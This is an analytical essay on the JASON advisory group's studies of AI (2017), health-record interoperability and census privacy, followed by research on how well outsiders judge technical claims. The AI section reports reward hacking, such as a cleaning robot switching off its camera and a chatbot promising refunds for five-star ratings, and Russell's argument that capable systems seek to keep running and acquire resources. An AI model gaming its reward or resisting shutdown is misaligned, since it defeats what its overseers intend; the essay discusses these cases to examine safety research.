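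JASON was also willing to disappoint people who had briefed it. It listed areas that it did not think were about to advance rapidly, among them rule-based systems and "biomimetic cognitive systems", meaning programs modelled on how people or animals think. The second of these seems close to the "cognitive architecture" approach to general AI, which John Laird of the University of Michigan had just presented to the group. JASON admitted that its list was subjective and that specialists would argue over it, but the list has held up well so far.

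The report's weak point is the research it didn't tell the department to fund. None of its six recommendations mentions systems that pursue the wrong goal. That omission makes sense if general systems are decades away, because research on controlling them can then wait. JASON did ask for work on the "ilities", some of which would have helped.

### What most researchers thought about the danger

JASON supported the phrase "at best uninformed" with one source, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). It was written by the AI100 panel, which Stanford University had set up to assess AI at regular intervals. JASON quoted the panel, which had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel added that nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own, or was likely to in the near future.

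This looked like a good source. The published summary of *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* describes all 17 authors as "deeply rooted in AI research", which slightly overstates the AI backgrounds of the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the legal scholar Ryan Calo but is true of most of the others. But it was an odd choice for the Pentagon, because Stone and colleagues had decided to write about life in North American cities and so had left out military applications.

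The bigger problem is the word "imminent". The AI100 panel looked ahead to 2030 and saw no danger by then, but JASON used this to support a much broader claim, that people who talked about existential threats did not know what they were talking about. Those people could have believed that the danger was real but forty years away.

Others made the same leap that year. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and sat on the AI100 panel, had a one-question poll sent to 193 fellows of the main American AI society. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67 per cent of respondents expected superintelligence, but not for at least 25 years. Etzioni presented this as evidence that experts did not see a threat to humanity, although he hadn't asked them about threats.

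Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a leading AI researcher who also briefed JASON, answered the poll. In November 2016, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had misread Russell's answer. Russell thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away but still worried about it. The article also cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from human-level AI at 15 per cent or higher.

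The best evidence on what specialists thought is the survey by Grace and colleagues. They wrote to all 1,634 researchers who published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The results came out in May 2017, too late for JASON to use.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces an argument of Russell's that the survey included. If a machine is choosing values for n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extremes when that helps the objective even slightly. For example, a delivery firm might ask a planner to minimise delivery times and not mention noise or fuel. The planner could then follow its instructions exactly by sending lorries through residential streets at full speed at four in the morning. Russell added that a capable enough system will try to keep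 itself running and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

The researchers' answers, in per cent, run here from the most dismissive on the left to the most concerned on the right.

| Question | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Not real: 11 | Not important: 19 | Moderately: 31 | Important: 34 | Among the most important: 5 |
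| How valuable is work on it now, compared with other AI problems? | Much less: 22 | Less: 41 | The same: 28 | More: 7 | Much more: 1.4 |
| How much should society prioritise AI safety research? | Much less: 5 | Less: 6 | As now: 41 | More: 35 | Much more: 12 |

Seventy per cent of respondents thought the argument described a problem of at least moderate importance. The median respondent also gave a 5 per cent chance that machines that outdo people at everything would lead to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. These answers suggest that many respondents did not consider the fear uninformed.

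The second row is more favourable to JASON. Sixty-three per cent thought the problem was less valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, which makes sense for people who expected such machines in 45 years. JASON could accurately have written that most researchers regarded the risk as real but not urgent.

JASON can be defended on other grounds too. The respondents were machine-learning researchers, not computer scientists in general, and four in five of those contacted did not reply. There is no mention of extinction in Russell's argument as the survey quoted it, so a respondent could call the argument important and still ridicule Elon Musk's warnings. Many researchers also thought the public was confused. AI Impacts sorted 74 answers to a question about the most important misunderstandings behind people's fears. The most common, with 13 answers, was that people underestimate how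 far away AGI is, and in seven answers researchers blamed fiction.

JASON may have had this public confusion in mind, since the passage begins with Hollywood robots. But the sentence refers to the claims themselves and gives statements by Musk and Stephen Hawking as examples. Journalists read it broadly. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* presented the absence of present signs as an assurance about the future. The same article quotes Max Tegmark, a cosmologist who co-founded an institute to study such risks, as agreeing with JASON that existential threats were unlikely in the near term, so even people worried about the risks accepted what AI100 had actually said.

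The sentence looks worse now than it did in 2017. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton co-wrote the 1986 paper on back-propagation that JASON's account of training starts from, and Bengio co-wrote one of its two textbooks. They may be wrong about the risk, but they are well informed about deep learning.

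### The missing subject

Six days before JASON's first briefing, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, mostly from Google and OpenAI, posted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They wanted to turn vague worries about AI into research problems people could start on. In their running example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may learn to switch off its camera, and one rewarded for cleaning up may make messes to clean. They called this reward hacking, which is what the shop's chatbot did when it promised refunds to get five stars. They also asked how people can supervise a system when checking its work properly takes too much time or money to do often.

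JASON did not cite the paper or any other work on alignment. It cited Amodei once in the footnotes, as the lead author of a speech recognition paper, to support a remark about how many processors a company can use at a time.

JASON came close to the subject of alignment on its own, in a section on reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries out actions and learns which ones raise a score. JASON described a program that had taught itself this way to play Atari games better than people. It did not ask what happens when the score is a poor measure of what the designers want, which is the first thing an alignment researcher would ask. That question rarely arises in a video game, because the aim is to get a high score.

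The sponsor's question about verifying and controlling AI systems practically invited JASON to consider whether a system might be doing the wrong task. JASON answered that the means of verification were immature. That answer covers systems that fail at their task, like the network that mistook a panda for a gibbon, but not systems that succeed at the wrong task, like Russell's planner or the cleaning robot. Greater reliability would not fix the second problem, because a more reliable planner would still send the lorries out at four every morning.

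The paper was only a few days old when JASON's briefings started, so missing it at that point is understandable. But the report took another six months, and the basic argument was much older. Russell and Dafoe traced it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. The omission shows how easily a group can replace an unfamiliar question with one it already knows how to answer.

### Whose errors were they?

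One explanation is that the generalists reproduced the specialists' consensus, and for AGI this is mostly right. The AI100 panel had also seen no sign of machines with general intelligence, and the researchers in the survey expected a long wait. A panel of AI specialists would probably have told the Pentagon much the same thing in 2017. JASON's mistake about AGI is therefore weak evidence about generalists, except that it shows they brought no independent insight to correct the consensus.

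It doesn't explain "at best uninformed", because there was no such consensus to reproduce.

The other explanation is that JASON's choice of briefers left out an important minority. The report's list of briefings counts against this, because the sponsor arranged the talks and Russell gave one of them, "Prospects for General Intelligence", on 6 July 2016. JASON took his work seriously enough to describe a system he had helped to build, which picks out possible nuclear tests from the readings of 147 seismic stations and should miss about 60 per cent fewer of them than the older method did. The report gives only the title of his talk, so he may not have raised the risks that day, but he had been warning of them in public for some time. In January 2017, the month of the report, Russell (2017) was urging the whole field to turn towards "provably beneficial systems".

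None of the 17 briefers came from OpenAI or DeepMind, then the two best-known organisations trying to build general intelligence with deep learning. Of the talks with general or human-level intelligence in the title, only one, by Honglak Lee of the University of Michigan, also mentioned deep learning. The people most likely to challenge JASON's view of AGI were therefore mostly absent, and the sponsor was at least partly responsible.

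The sentence about computer scientists was JASON's own mistake. In its questions, which JASON printed at the back of the report, the sponsor had written that "many leading AI researchers" had expressed concern in an open letter of January 2015. JASON described the same letter in its introduction but named only Hawking and Musk among the signatories, and cited a newspaper. Norvig and Russell had also signed the letter, and JASON could have asked them why when they spoke to it that summer.

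## What happened when JASON advised on health data and census privacy?

Specialists took seven years to publish a full review of JASON's cybersecurity report, but a federal task force replied to its study of health records, finished in 2013, within months of its release. JASON's 2020 study of census privacy appeared during an argument between demographers and computer scientists. Its main advice was sound in both cases. The health study exaggerated how much had to be rebuilt, and specialists corrected it. In the census study, JASON approved an experiment whose best-known figures critics soon attacked, although later work by the Census Bureau supports JASON's conclusion.

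### Records that could not travel

By July 2013 the US government had made more than $15.5 billion available to hospitals and doctors who adopted electronic health records. The Department of Health and Human Services asked JASON how to turn those records into large, up-to-date datasets for research and public health.

JASON's *A Robust Health Data Infrastructure* (2014) concluded that providers first had to be able to exchange records. Only 30 per cent of hospitals and 10 per cent of outpatient practices received data from the organisations set up to share them. Even where records were exchanged, the result was "little more than replacing fax machines", because they were sent as formatted pages. A doctor can read about a patient's penicillin allergy on such a page, but the hospital's software can't use that information to block a prescription.

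JASON's remedy was the application programming interface (API), a published set of requests that one program accepts from others. With an API, a drug-safety app could retrieve a patient's list of medicines from any hospital's system. JASON wanted the government to make publishing APIs a condition of the next stage of its subsidy scheme, and to have outside programmers test them at regular events.

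The APIs were part of a much larger design. In JASON's example, a patient uses her phone to ask whether the painkiller Advil will interact with her other medicines. One service confirms who she is, a second checks that her privacy settings allow the request, and a third issues a single-use key. A search computer uses the key to find her record, which stays encrypted until it reaches her app.

Each item in the record, even a single blood-pressure reading, would carry its own permissions. Because nobody would set thousands of these by hand, patients would choose a "privacy bundle" designed by an organisation they trusted. JASON gave the government 12 months to define an architecture, and wrote that "only" a comprehensive and overarching one could solve the problem.

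JASON also listed 15 obstacles to a national system but addressed only the seven it considered technical. It set aside who should pay, who is liable when software causes a medical error, and which agency is in charge. This fit its habit of avoiding policy, but the vendors had commercial reasons to keep their systems closed, and no technical design would remove those reasons.

### Who had said it first

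Much of the diagnosis came from the 18 briefers. JASON listed themes that emerged from their discussions, including the comparison with fax machines, the barrier created by vendors' proprietary systems, and the low standard the subsidy scheme had set for exchanging data. All three reappear in JASON's own argument.

The remedy was not new either. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had called for a similar architecture in 2010. A member of the later task force pointed this out in SMART Platforms' *SMART Advice on JASON and PCAST* (2014). By then, SMART, a project based at Boston Children's Hospital, had spent four years working on open specifications for connecting apps to health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), one of the two offices that requested JASON's study, funded the project, and ONC's *Innovation in Population Data Analytics*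 dates the first grant to 2010. JASON's references include a 2012 article by Kenneth Mandl, who led SMART.

So ONC was paying for open APIs three years before JASON recommended them. ONC's *A Robust Health Data Infrastructure* welcomed the report and described its findings as "consistent with our intent". As with the cybersecurity centres, JASON independently supported something its sponsor already wanted to do.

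JASON's briefers included two people from Microsoft, which ran a personal health record called HealthVault, and one from HIMSS, an association for health technology, but nobody from Epic, Cerner or the other companies that sold hospitals their main record systems. JASON wrote that its design would break the "stranglehold" of those closed systems, but it hadn't invited their makers to describe what the systems could do. It worked from briefings and public documents, and did not report testing any vendor's product.

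### What the specialists corrected

ONC set up a task force, drawn from two federal advisory committees, to respond to the report. According to Health Data Management's *Health Providers Support Public APIs to Achieve Interoperability*, its members agreed with the report's central point that the lack of an architecture supporting standard APIs was a major impediment.

Fierce Healthcare's *JASON task force* reported in September 2014 that Micky Tripathi, the task force's co-chair, said current record systems had "much more functionality" than JASON gave them credit for. The task force thought JASON had used out-of-date data, and advised ONC to adopt only some of its findings. The missing vendors may explain part of this error. JASON was also unlucky in its timing. It finished in November 2013, before the second stage of the subsidy scheme, which demanded more of the software, began in 2014.

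Preserving the data's meaning across different medical vocabularies was a deeper difficulty. JASON's design had a layer for translating between them, and JASON described the design as "agnostic" about whether everyone would adopt one vocabulary or software would translate among many. Thomas Beale, who had helped create an open standard for health records called openEHR, told the task force in *JASON Submission* (Beale, 2014) that "health data are not like airline bookings", because one system may have to describe injuries, depression, childbirth and dozens of types of cancer, each at several levels of detail.

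One hospital might record "penicillin allergy" for a patient who once had a mild rash, while another uses the phrase only for a life-threatening reaction. An API will transmit the phrase unchanged, and the second hospital will misread it. JASON knew about this translation problem, but its diagram gave translation a separate layer, which made the hardest part of the work look like one component among several.

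SMART Platforms made the related point that choosing the right technologies doesn't make two systems compatible. Somebody still has to specify exactly which data, medical codes and login steps they will use, in what specialists call a profile. JASON had left this work to committees, and it became most of what the industry did next.

### From JASON to the Argonauts

The industry adopted a standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). HL7, the main standards body for health data, began work on it in 2011. JASON's 2013 report cites no source on it.

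A year later, a second JASON study, *Data for Individual Health* (2014), devoted several pages to FHIR. FHIR divides a record into "resources" such as Patient or Medication, each with a standard name and fields. Each resource has a web address, so a program can fetch a patient's medicines much as a browser fetches a page. SMART had already converted its apps to use FHIR and added a way for patients to approve an app without giving it their passwords.

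JASON concluded that with some further work on FHIR, the goal of exchanging records could be "largely met". It presented this as a step toward its full architecture, which it had always said could be built in stages. Still, this conclusion is very different from saying that only a comprehensive architecture would do. In 2013 JASON had sketched a simple system of web interfaces as the last of three cut-down versions, and warned that it had "significant drawbacks". FHIR can deliver single items of data, which that system could not, but is otherwise closer to it than to the full design. The briefers for the second study included vendors of electronic records, which may have helped change JASON's view.

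On 4 December 2014, HL7 announced the Argonaut Project, named after the crew of the mythical Jason. Epic, Cerner, Meditech and other vendors agreed to help pay for two FHIR profiles by May 2015. One would cover 16 basic items, including medications, allergies and laboratory results, and the other would retrieve whole documents. The project included no overarching architecture or privacy bundle.

People involved in the project disagree about who deserves the credit:

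- John Halamka, a hospital technology chief who helped start Argonaut, called it a response to both JASON reports and the task force in Geekdoctor's *Kindling FHIR* (2014). He also said that the idea arose at a Greek restaurant in Washington after a meeting of the two advisory committees, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Halamka*.
- HL7's *The Argonaut Project* mentions the task force's recommendations but not JASON's own.
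- Tripathi, whose organisation managed the project, said it showed that private industry could now take the lead, as HealthExec's *New Argonaut Project is collaborative effort to drive FHIR standard* reported.
- The SMART team, in SMART Health IT's *Meaningful Use*, places an "elite" JASON report before a federal rule of October 2015, and credits that rule with encouraging the formation of Argonaut. The dates don't fit, because Argonaut was ten months old by then.

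JASON's report led ONC to create the task force, whose co-chair went on to manage Argonaut, but JASON did not supply the technology or the basic idea. Mandl, who had worked on the problem for years, said that the task force "really moved the needle". Competing vendors might have agreed on FHIR anyway, since several organisations were already testing it, but they would probably have taken longer.

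JASON's most practical recommendation, compulsory APIs, has been very successful. Halamka warned in 2014 against writing immature standards into regulations, and the government waited a little. Congress required open APIs in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and ONC's detailed rule followed in 2020. SMART Health IT's *21st Century Cures Act* says that the SMART team successfully lobbied for the API requirement. Patients can now use Apple's Health app to collect their records from hundreds of health systems.

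### How a census table can reveal a person

The Census Bureau must publish detailed counts without revealing anyone's answers, and these two duties conflict. If a block has three residents, and the published tables give their mean age as 40, their median age as 30 and the only child's age as 8, then the third resident must be 3 × 40 − 30 − 8 = 82. The Bureau published billions of statistics from the 2010 census, and a computer can combine them in the same way for the whole country.

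The Census Bureau's own scientists reconstructed a record for each of the 308.7 million people counted in 2010, and 46 per cent of the records matched a real person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity exactly. They then linked the records to commercial lists of names and addresses and confirmed the identity of 52 million people, or 17 per cent of the population.

The Bureau asked JASON whether this weakness was real. In *Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census* (2020), JASON judged the Bureau's analysis scientifically valid. It then discussed the planned remedy, differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists had introduced in 2006.

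Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from what the Bureau publishes. The Bureau adds random noise to each count before releasing it. If D and D′ are two versions of the data that differ in one person's record, then for every result x that the Bureau might publish,

P(x from D) ≤ e^ε × P(x from D′)

The number ε is the privacy loss. A small ε means that the published result would have been almost as likely without the person.

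Suppose a neighbour knows that three veterans live on a block and thinks there is an even chance that Maria is a fourth. The Bureau adds noise k to the true count with probability ⅓ × (½)^|k|, so the published count is exact a third of the time, one too high a sixth of the time and one too low a sixth of the time. Larger errors are less likely. If the Bureau publishes a count of 4, the probability of that result was ⅓ if Maria is a veteran and ⅙ if she isn't, so the neighbour's estimate rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The ratio of those two probabilities is 2, and ε is its natural logarithm, about 0.69.

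The Bureau could add less noise, so that the ratio is 10 and ε is about 2.3. It would then publish the exact count 82 per cent of the time, but the neighbour's estimate would rise to 91 per cent. JASON told the Bureau that it would have to balance accuracy against privacy. Mathematics can describe that trade-off but can't determine how much privacy to give up for a more accurate count.

The average error in the first version is 1.3 people. That hardly matters for a town of 40,000, but it is about a third of a group of four. The privacy losses from different tables also add up, so every extra table requires more noise or a larger total ε.

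Noise also produces impossible results, such as a block with −2 children. The Bureau corrected these to make the published tables consistent, but the corrections cause other errors. If 100 blocks contain no children, the noise in their counts averages out to zero, but changing every negative count to zero adds about 67 children who don't exist. If the state's total is fixed, other blocks have to lose the same number. JASON returned to this conflict in a follow-up report, *Consistency of Data Products and Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census* (2022).

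### The argument over the census

Many computer scientists defended the Bureau, but many demographers thought it was damaging essential data to prevent a theoretical harm. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota argued in 2021 that much of the experiment's success could be luck.

For example, a block of 100 people whose ages are spread evenly over 80 years has 160 possible combinations of age and sex. A random guess will match at least one resident with probability 1 − (159/160)^100, or about 47 per cent. A high match rate therefore proves little without a comparison to guessing.

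In 2023 a Bureau team led by John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, reported that an attacker using only the published tables could confirm that every record they had reconstructed was correct, with ages grouped into bands, in 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people. The attacker could also infer, with 95 per cent accuracy, the answers of 3.4 million people in those blocks who are hard to guess because their race or ethnicity differed from that of most of their neighbours. JASON seems to have been right that the weakness was real, but these results are better evidence for it than the 17 per cent figure.

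The demographers had a stronger case on accuracy. Christopher Kenny and colleagues found in 2021 that a trial version of the protected data tended to undercount racially and politically mixed precincts. The Bureau raised its total ε from 12.2 in that trial to 19.61 for the final redistricting data, which made the counts more accurate but weakened the privacy guarantee. JASON had identified the right trade-off, but data users had more influence on how the Bureau balanced accuracy against privacy.

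### Why the census suited JASON better

The core mathematical problem in the census question did not change while JASON studied it, since the 2010 tables were already public and the definition of differential privacy was fixed. Health records, however, changed so quickly that JASON's account of them was out of date within a year.

The Census Bureau also held the data and ran the experiment, whereas the health department did not own the vendors' systems. This improved the evidence, but JASON was still not independent, because it assessed the Bureau's analysis rather than running its own attack on the data. Anyone can try to reconstruct records from the published tables, but confirming the matches requires the confidential answers, which only people sworn in by the Bureau may legally see. Ruggles and Van Riper still raised a serious question without seeing those answers, because the Bureau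 had described its method and published its match rates.

In both cases, specialists improved on JASON's work by responding publicly. The vendors' supporters could point to what existing software did, and the demographers could run a simulation.

JASON does not appear to have published a study of large language models. The newest report in the Federation of American Scientists' selection of JASON reports predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A classified study may exist, but outside specialists could not correct it.

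## How well do capable outsiders judge technical claims?

Able scientists from outside a field usually judge its claims less well than specialists do, and years of seminars and reading may not bring them to the specialists' level. But specialists often favour their own field, so a generalist panel can still be the better choice when that bias is large. A handful of JASON studies can't establish either point. Better evidence comes from grant review, a sociologist who passed for a physicist, and forecasters who argued about AI. None of this research tested a JASON-style panel on alignment evidence, but each study tested something such a panel would have to do.

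### Grant reviewers from outside the field

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on diseases of the hormone system. The organisers recruited 142 reviewers from the school's staff, who averaged 101 publications each. About a third had published on these diseases, another third had only written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no link to the subject. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who wrote them or what the other reviewers thought.

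To measure how far each reviewer was from each proposal, a librarian labelled the proposals with standard medical keywords, about 12 apiece. The researchers then counted how often the same keywords appeared on each reviewer's own papers. If p is the list of a proposal's keywords and r is the reviewer's list of counts, their closeness depends on the angle θ between them:

cos θ = (p · r) ÷ (|p| × |r|)

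For a proposal labelled "insulin" and "obesity", a reviewer with ten papers on each scores 1, the closest possible match. A reviewer with ten papers on insulin and ten on asthma scores 0.5, and one who has only worked on asthma scores 0.

Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers whose expertise was furthest from a proposal's topic scored it about one point higher than the closest reviewers did. This is a large effect. Ranking the 150 proposals using only the closest reviewers' scores moved the average proposal by 31.8 places. The rankings mattered because the top 12 proposals each won $2,500 and a better chance at a share of $1 million.

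Their explanation is that most readers can see a proposal's merits, but noticing its flaws takes expertise. The experiment can't prove this, because nobody knows how good the proposals really were, and the closest reviewers might have been too harsh. But the data don't fit the obvious alternatives. If specialists had been marking down their rivals, scores should have dropped suddenly for the very closest proposals, but they fell steadily. If outsiders had been guessing, their scores should have been more scattered than the specialists', and they weren't.

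The lack of extra scatter makes large panels less useful. Averaging reduces random errors, but if twenty outsiders all overlook the same flaw, their average score won't reflect it. Generalists who judged an alignment claim this way would tend to be too generous to the developer, and adding more of them wouldn't help.

Unlike these reviewers, JASON members spend weeks on a subject, question its specialists and argue with one another. The experiment therefore measures what an outsider misses on a first reading, and a summer study might catch some of it. But every reviewer in the experiment was a medical researcher, and physics is much further from alignment than asthma research is from diabetes research.

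The same experiment found no sign that outsiders are more open to new ideas. It measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 possible pairs, so six new pairs would make it 9 per cent novel. Reviewers gave the most novel proposals markedly lower scores, though those proposals may really have been worse, and reviewers from outside the field penalised novelty about as much as those within it.

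Panel members also discuss their views, which the medical reviewers could not do. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects, saw other people's scores and could then change their own. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. So a lone specialist who spots a flaw might well persuade a group of generalists. But how close the other reviewers' fields were made no measurable difference, which suggests that an ill-informed critic might persuade them just as easily.

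### When a biased specialist is still worth hearing

Specialists were more generous than outsiders at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which, unlike the medical school, does not hide applicants' names. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, studied almost 100,000 NIH applications and the committees that reviewed them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

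Quality was harder to measure, because a rejected project normally leaves nothing to measure. Li used large grants because applicants for them have often nearly finished the research before they apply, and tend to publish it even if the NIH turns them down. She matched each application to papers the applicant published soon afterwards, and measured quality by the citations to those papers.

Reviewers are more likely to cite good scientists, so an applicant they have cited may win funding because of better work rather than favouritism. To separate these explanations, Li used the fact that NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Each additional permanent member who worked in an applicant's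 area raised the chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as a sizeable improvement in the application would have.

These committees were also better at recognising good work in their members' own areas. Li used a simple model to explain how the two effects combine. A committee can fund an application or spend the money elsewhere for a value of U. A reviewer from another field has poor information but no stake, and recommends an application if its expected quality is above U. A reviewer from the applicant's own field has better information but gains a private benefit B when the field gets money, so they recommend any application with an expected quality above U − B.

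As a hypothetical example, suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and U is 60. Funding a project of quality 80 then gains 20 points, and funding one of quality 50 loses 10. The last column averages these gains and losses over all applications, counting rejected ones as zero.

| Reviewer | Recommends | Average quality of those projects | Gain per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist with no bias | everything above 60 | 80 | 8.0 |
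| Specialist with a bias of 5 | everything above 55 | 77.5 | 7.9 |
| Specialist with a bias of 20 | everything above 40 | 70 | 6.0 |
| Outsider who can only tell the better half from the worse half | everything above 50 | 75 | 7.5 |
| Outsider who can't tell them apart at all | nothing | – | 0 |

A small bias does little harm, because the specialist makes mistakes only on projects that fall just short of the standard. Once the bias exceeds 10, the outsider with rough knowledge does better than the specialist. Above 40, the specialist's recommendations are worth less than U on average, and the committee should ignore them.

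At the NIH, reviewers' expertise improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. In a draft paper, Li estimated that treating applicants close to the reviewers as if they were strangers would lower the quality of the funded research by 2 to 3 per cent. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li wrote that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" its costs. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3 per cent.

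That figure leaves out some of the harm that bias can do. In *When the experts are biased*, Love reports Li's worry that researchers will put less effort into their work and applications if they expect a committee to be biased against their field. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a fashionable field can produce many of them without being right.

The grant studies differ on whether specialists are harsh or generous, and Boudreau and colleagues suggest that the applicants' names and the open discussion at the NIH may explain the difference. The studies agree that people close to a subject probably see differences that others miss. We can't infer from either result how large B is in alignment, where many specialists work for the companies whose models they would be judging, and it could easily be larger than in medicine.

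JASON's working method is one way to address conflicts of interest, because the people who write the conclusions have nothing to gain from them. But as Li told the American Economic Association, it is hard to get people's information without their conflicts of interest. A generalist who can't check a biased briefer's claims will repeat the bias and give it more credibility.

### Passing for a physicist

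Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, began interviewing physicists in 1972 about their search for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly every conference and workshop in the field and talked physics over coffee and dinner. He could not do the calculations, write the papers or help to build the detectors, but he came to think he understood the subject well enough to make reasonable technical judgements.

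Collins uses the term interactional expertise for the ability to discuss a field fluently with the people who work in it. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work itself. According to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, Collins and his colleague Robert Evans equate interactional expertise with fluency in a language, which someone can acquire without sharing its speakers' way of life. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes it as the medium in which peer review and review committees work.

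To test the idea, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist in the field answered. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which it was, and two thought that Collins was the real physicist. Collins thought he had done more than bluff well, and in the news report *Faking it for physicists* (2006) he took the result as proof that outsiders such as peer reviewers and journalists can acquire this expertise without formal study.

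The result is encouraging for a panel of generalists, but Collins needed about thirty years to achieve it, ten of them very intense. By comparison, JASON's cybersecurity study involved eighteen hours of briefings.

### Good physicists who did badly

Collins repeated the test in 2015 to see how much he had forgotten. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016), a chapter of his book on the first detection, describes both tests. The second test had eight questions and added two comparison groups: three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. The markers scored each answer from 1, for someone who clearly did not know the subject, to 4, for someone who did, so totals could range from 8 to 32.

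| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | from 2 physicists in other fields | from 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 22 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 physicists from neighbouring fields | 19 | 23 | 18 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 18 | 19 |

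The specialists gave Collins marks close to those they gave other specialists. They gave the neighbouring physicists an average of 2.4 points per answer, where 2 meant "unconvincing", which was barely above the social scientists' average. Yet these physicists knew something about the subject. The best of them had learned about it over the years from seminars, popular articles, and papers they read for peer review and policy committees. A JASON member might keep up with AI in much the same way.

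The marks from physicists in other fields are even more relevant to a review panel, which has to recognise good answers given by other people. The two markers worked on optics theory and particle physics. One gave the specialists 25 and everyone else 18 or 19, so this marker distinguished the real experts even from Collins. The other gave all four groups between 17 and 19, which is close to marking at random. Collins was puzzled by the more accurate marker's performance and wondered whether that marker had reacted to the style of the answers.

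With so few people, repeating the test could change any of these averages considerably. The markers also worked alone and couldn't ask follow-up questions, whereas asking such questions is a large part of what JASON does. Still, the two social scientists who knew Collins's work separated the groups better than the two physicists did, so the results don't suggest that general ability in physics is a good substitute for contact with the field.

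The test also used questions whose answers specialists know. A panel on alignment would face questions on which specialists disagree, and fluency may be less useful there. *Expertise revisited II* restates Collins and Evans's view that citizens should not be able to join technical disputes merely by claiming interactional expertise, and that such expertise is rarely relevant to those disputes.

### How expertise fades

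Collins was sure he had won one disagreement with the physicists, but after many inquiries he found that his knowledge was ten years out of date. The question was which kinds of noise a detector escapes if it is built underground. Moving masses pull on the detector's mirrors by gravity, and Collins thought the main reason for building underground was to escape the pull of air, whose density changes with the wind. A shallow tunnel would be enough for that. By then, physicists had calculated that the effect of air was small and that the serious problem came from tiny ripples in the ground, which only a much deeper tunnel would avoid.

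He had once known the right answer but hadn't noticed that it had changed. A panel that studied alignment for a summer and then advised a government for several years would run the same risk, and its knowledge would probably go out of date sooner because the models change quickly.

Collins thought he could repair such gaps with a few emails, but he found it much harder to keep up with the people. In two days of emails about the 2015 detection, he counted 45 senders and roughly knew 20 of them. A few years earlier, he would have known around 40. This mattered because physicists interpret a claim partly by who makes it. When he told one scientist that an argument in the emails seemed very weird, the scientist agreed but said it was less weird considering who had made it.

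Collins's main example is the physicist Joe Weber. Around 1970, Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, but other physicists eventually stopped believing him. In 1996 he published a paper linking his old results to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked people in the field about it and found that nobody else had read it. They had dismissed it because Weber wrote it. To an outsider, the paper looks like work that could win a Nobel prize, and in 2015 it still passed the automatic screening of physicists' main preprint server.

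A generalist who read that paper carefully would have been worse informed than a specialist who had ignored it. Knowing whose work to ignore is the sort of unwritten knowledge that JASON relies on its briefers to supply. Gerald Joyce's estimate that a member needs about 14 years to learn who the important people are looks reasonable in light of this example. However, a field that ignores people with bad reputations will occasionally ignore someone who is right.

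### How to choose between specialists

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgement in fields where they lack expertise. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), he argues that these experts usually lack some of the evidence or skills the new field requires, and should be much less confident than they tend to be. Success in one field makes the problem worse by giving people unearned confidence in another. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease, is a well-known example. JASON's remark that fears about AI were "at best uninformed" looks like another.

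Ballantyne accepts that experts must sometimes judge questions outside their own field, because many important questions belong to several fields at once. He recommends that they collaborate across fields and learn enough of the other field to know what they are missing. JASON does both to some extent. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the relevant knowledge its members can learn in a few weeks.

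In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a complete novice could sensibly choose between two experts who disagree. He suggests five kinds of evidence: how well each expert argues and answers objections, how many other experts agree, what credentials each has, whether either has an interest in the outcome, and how often each has been right before.

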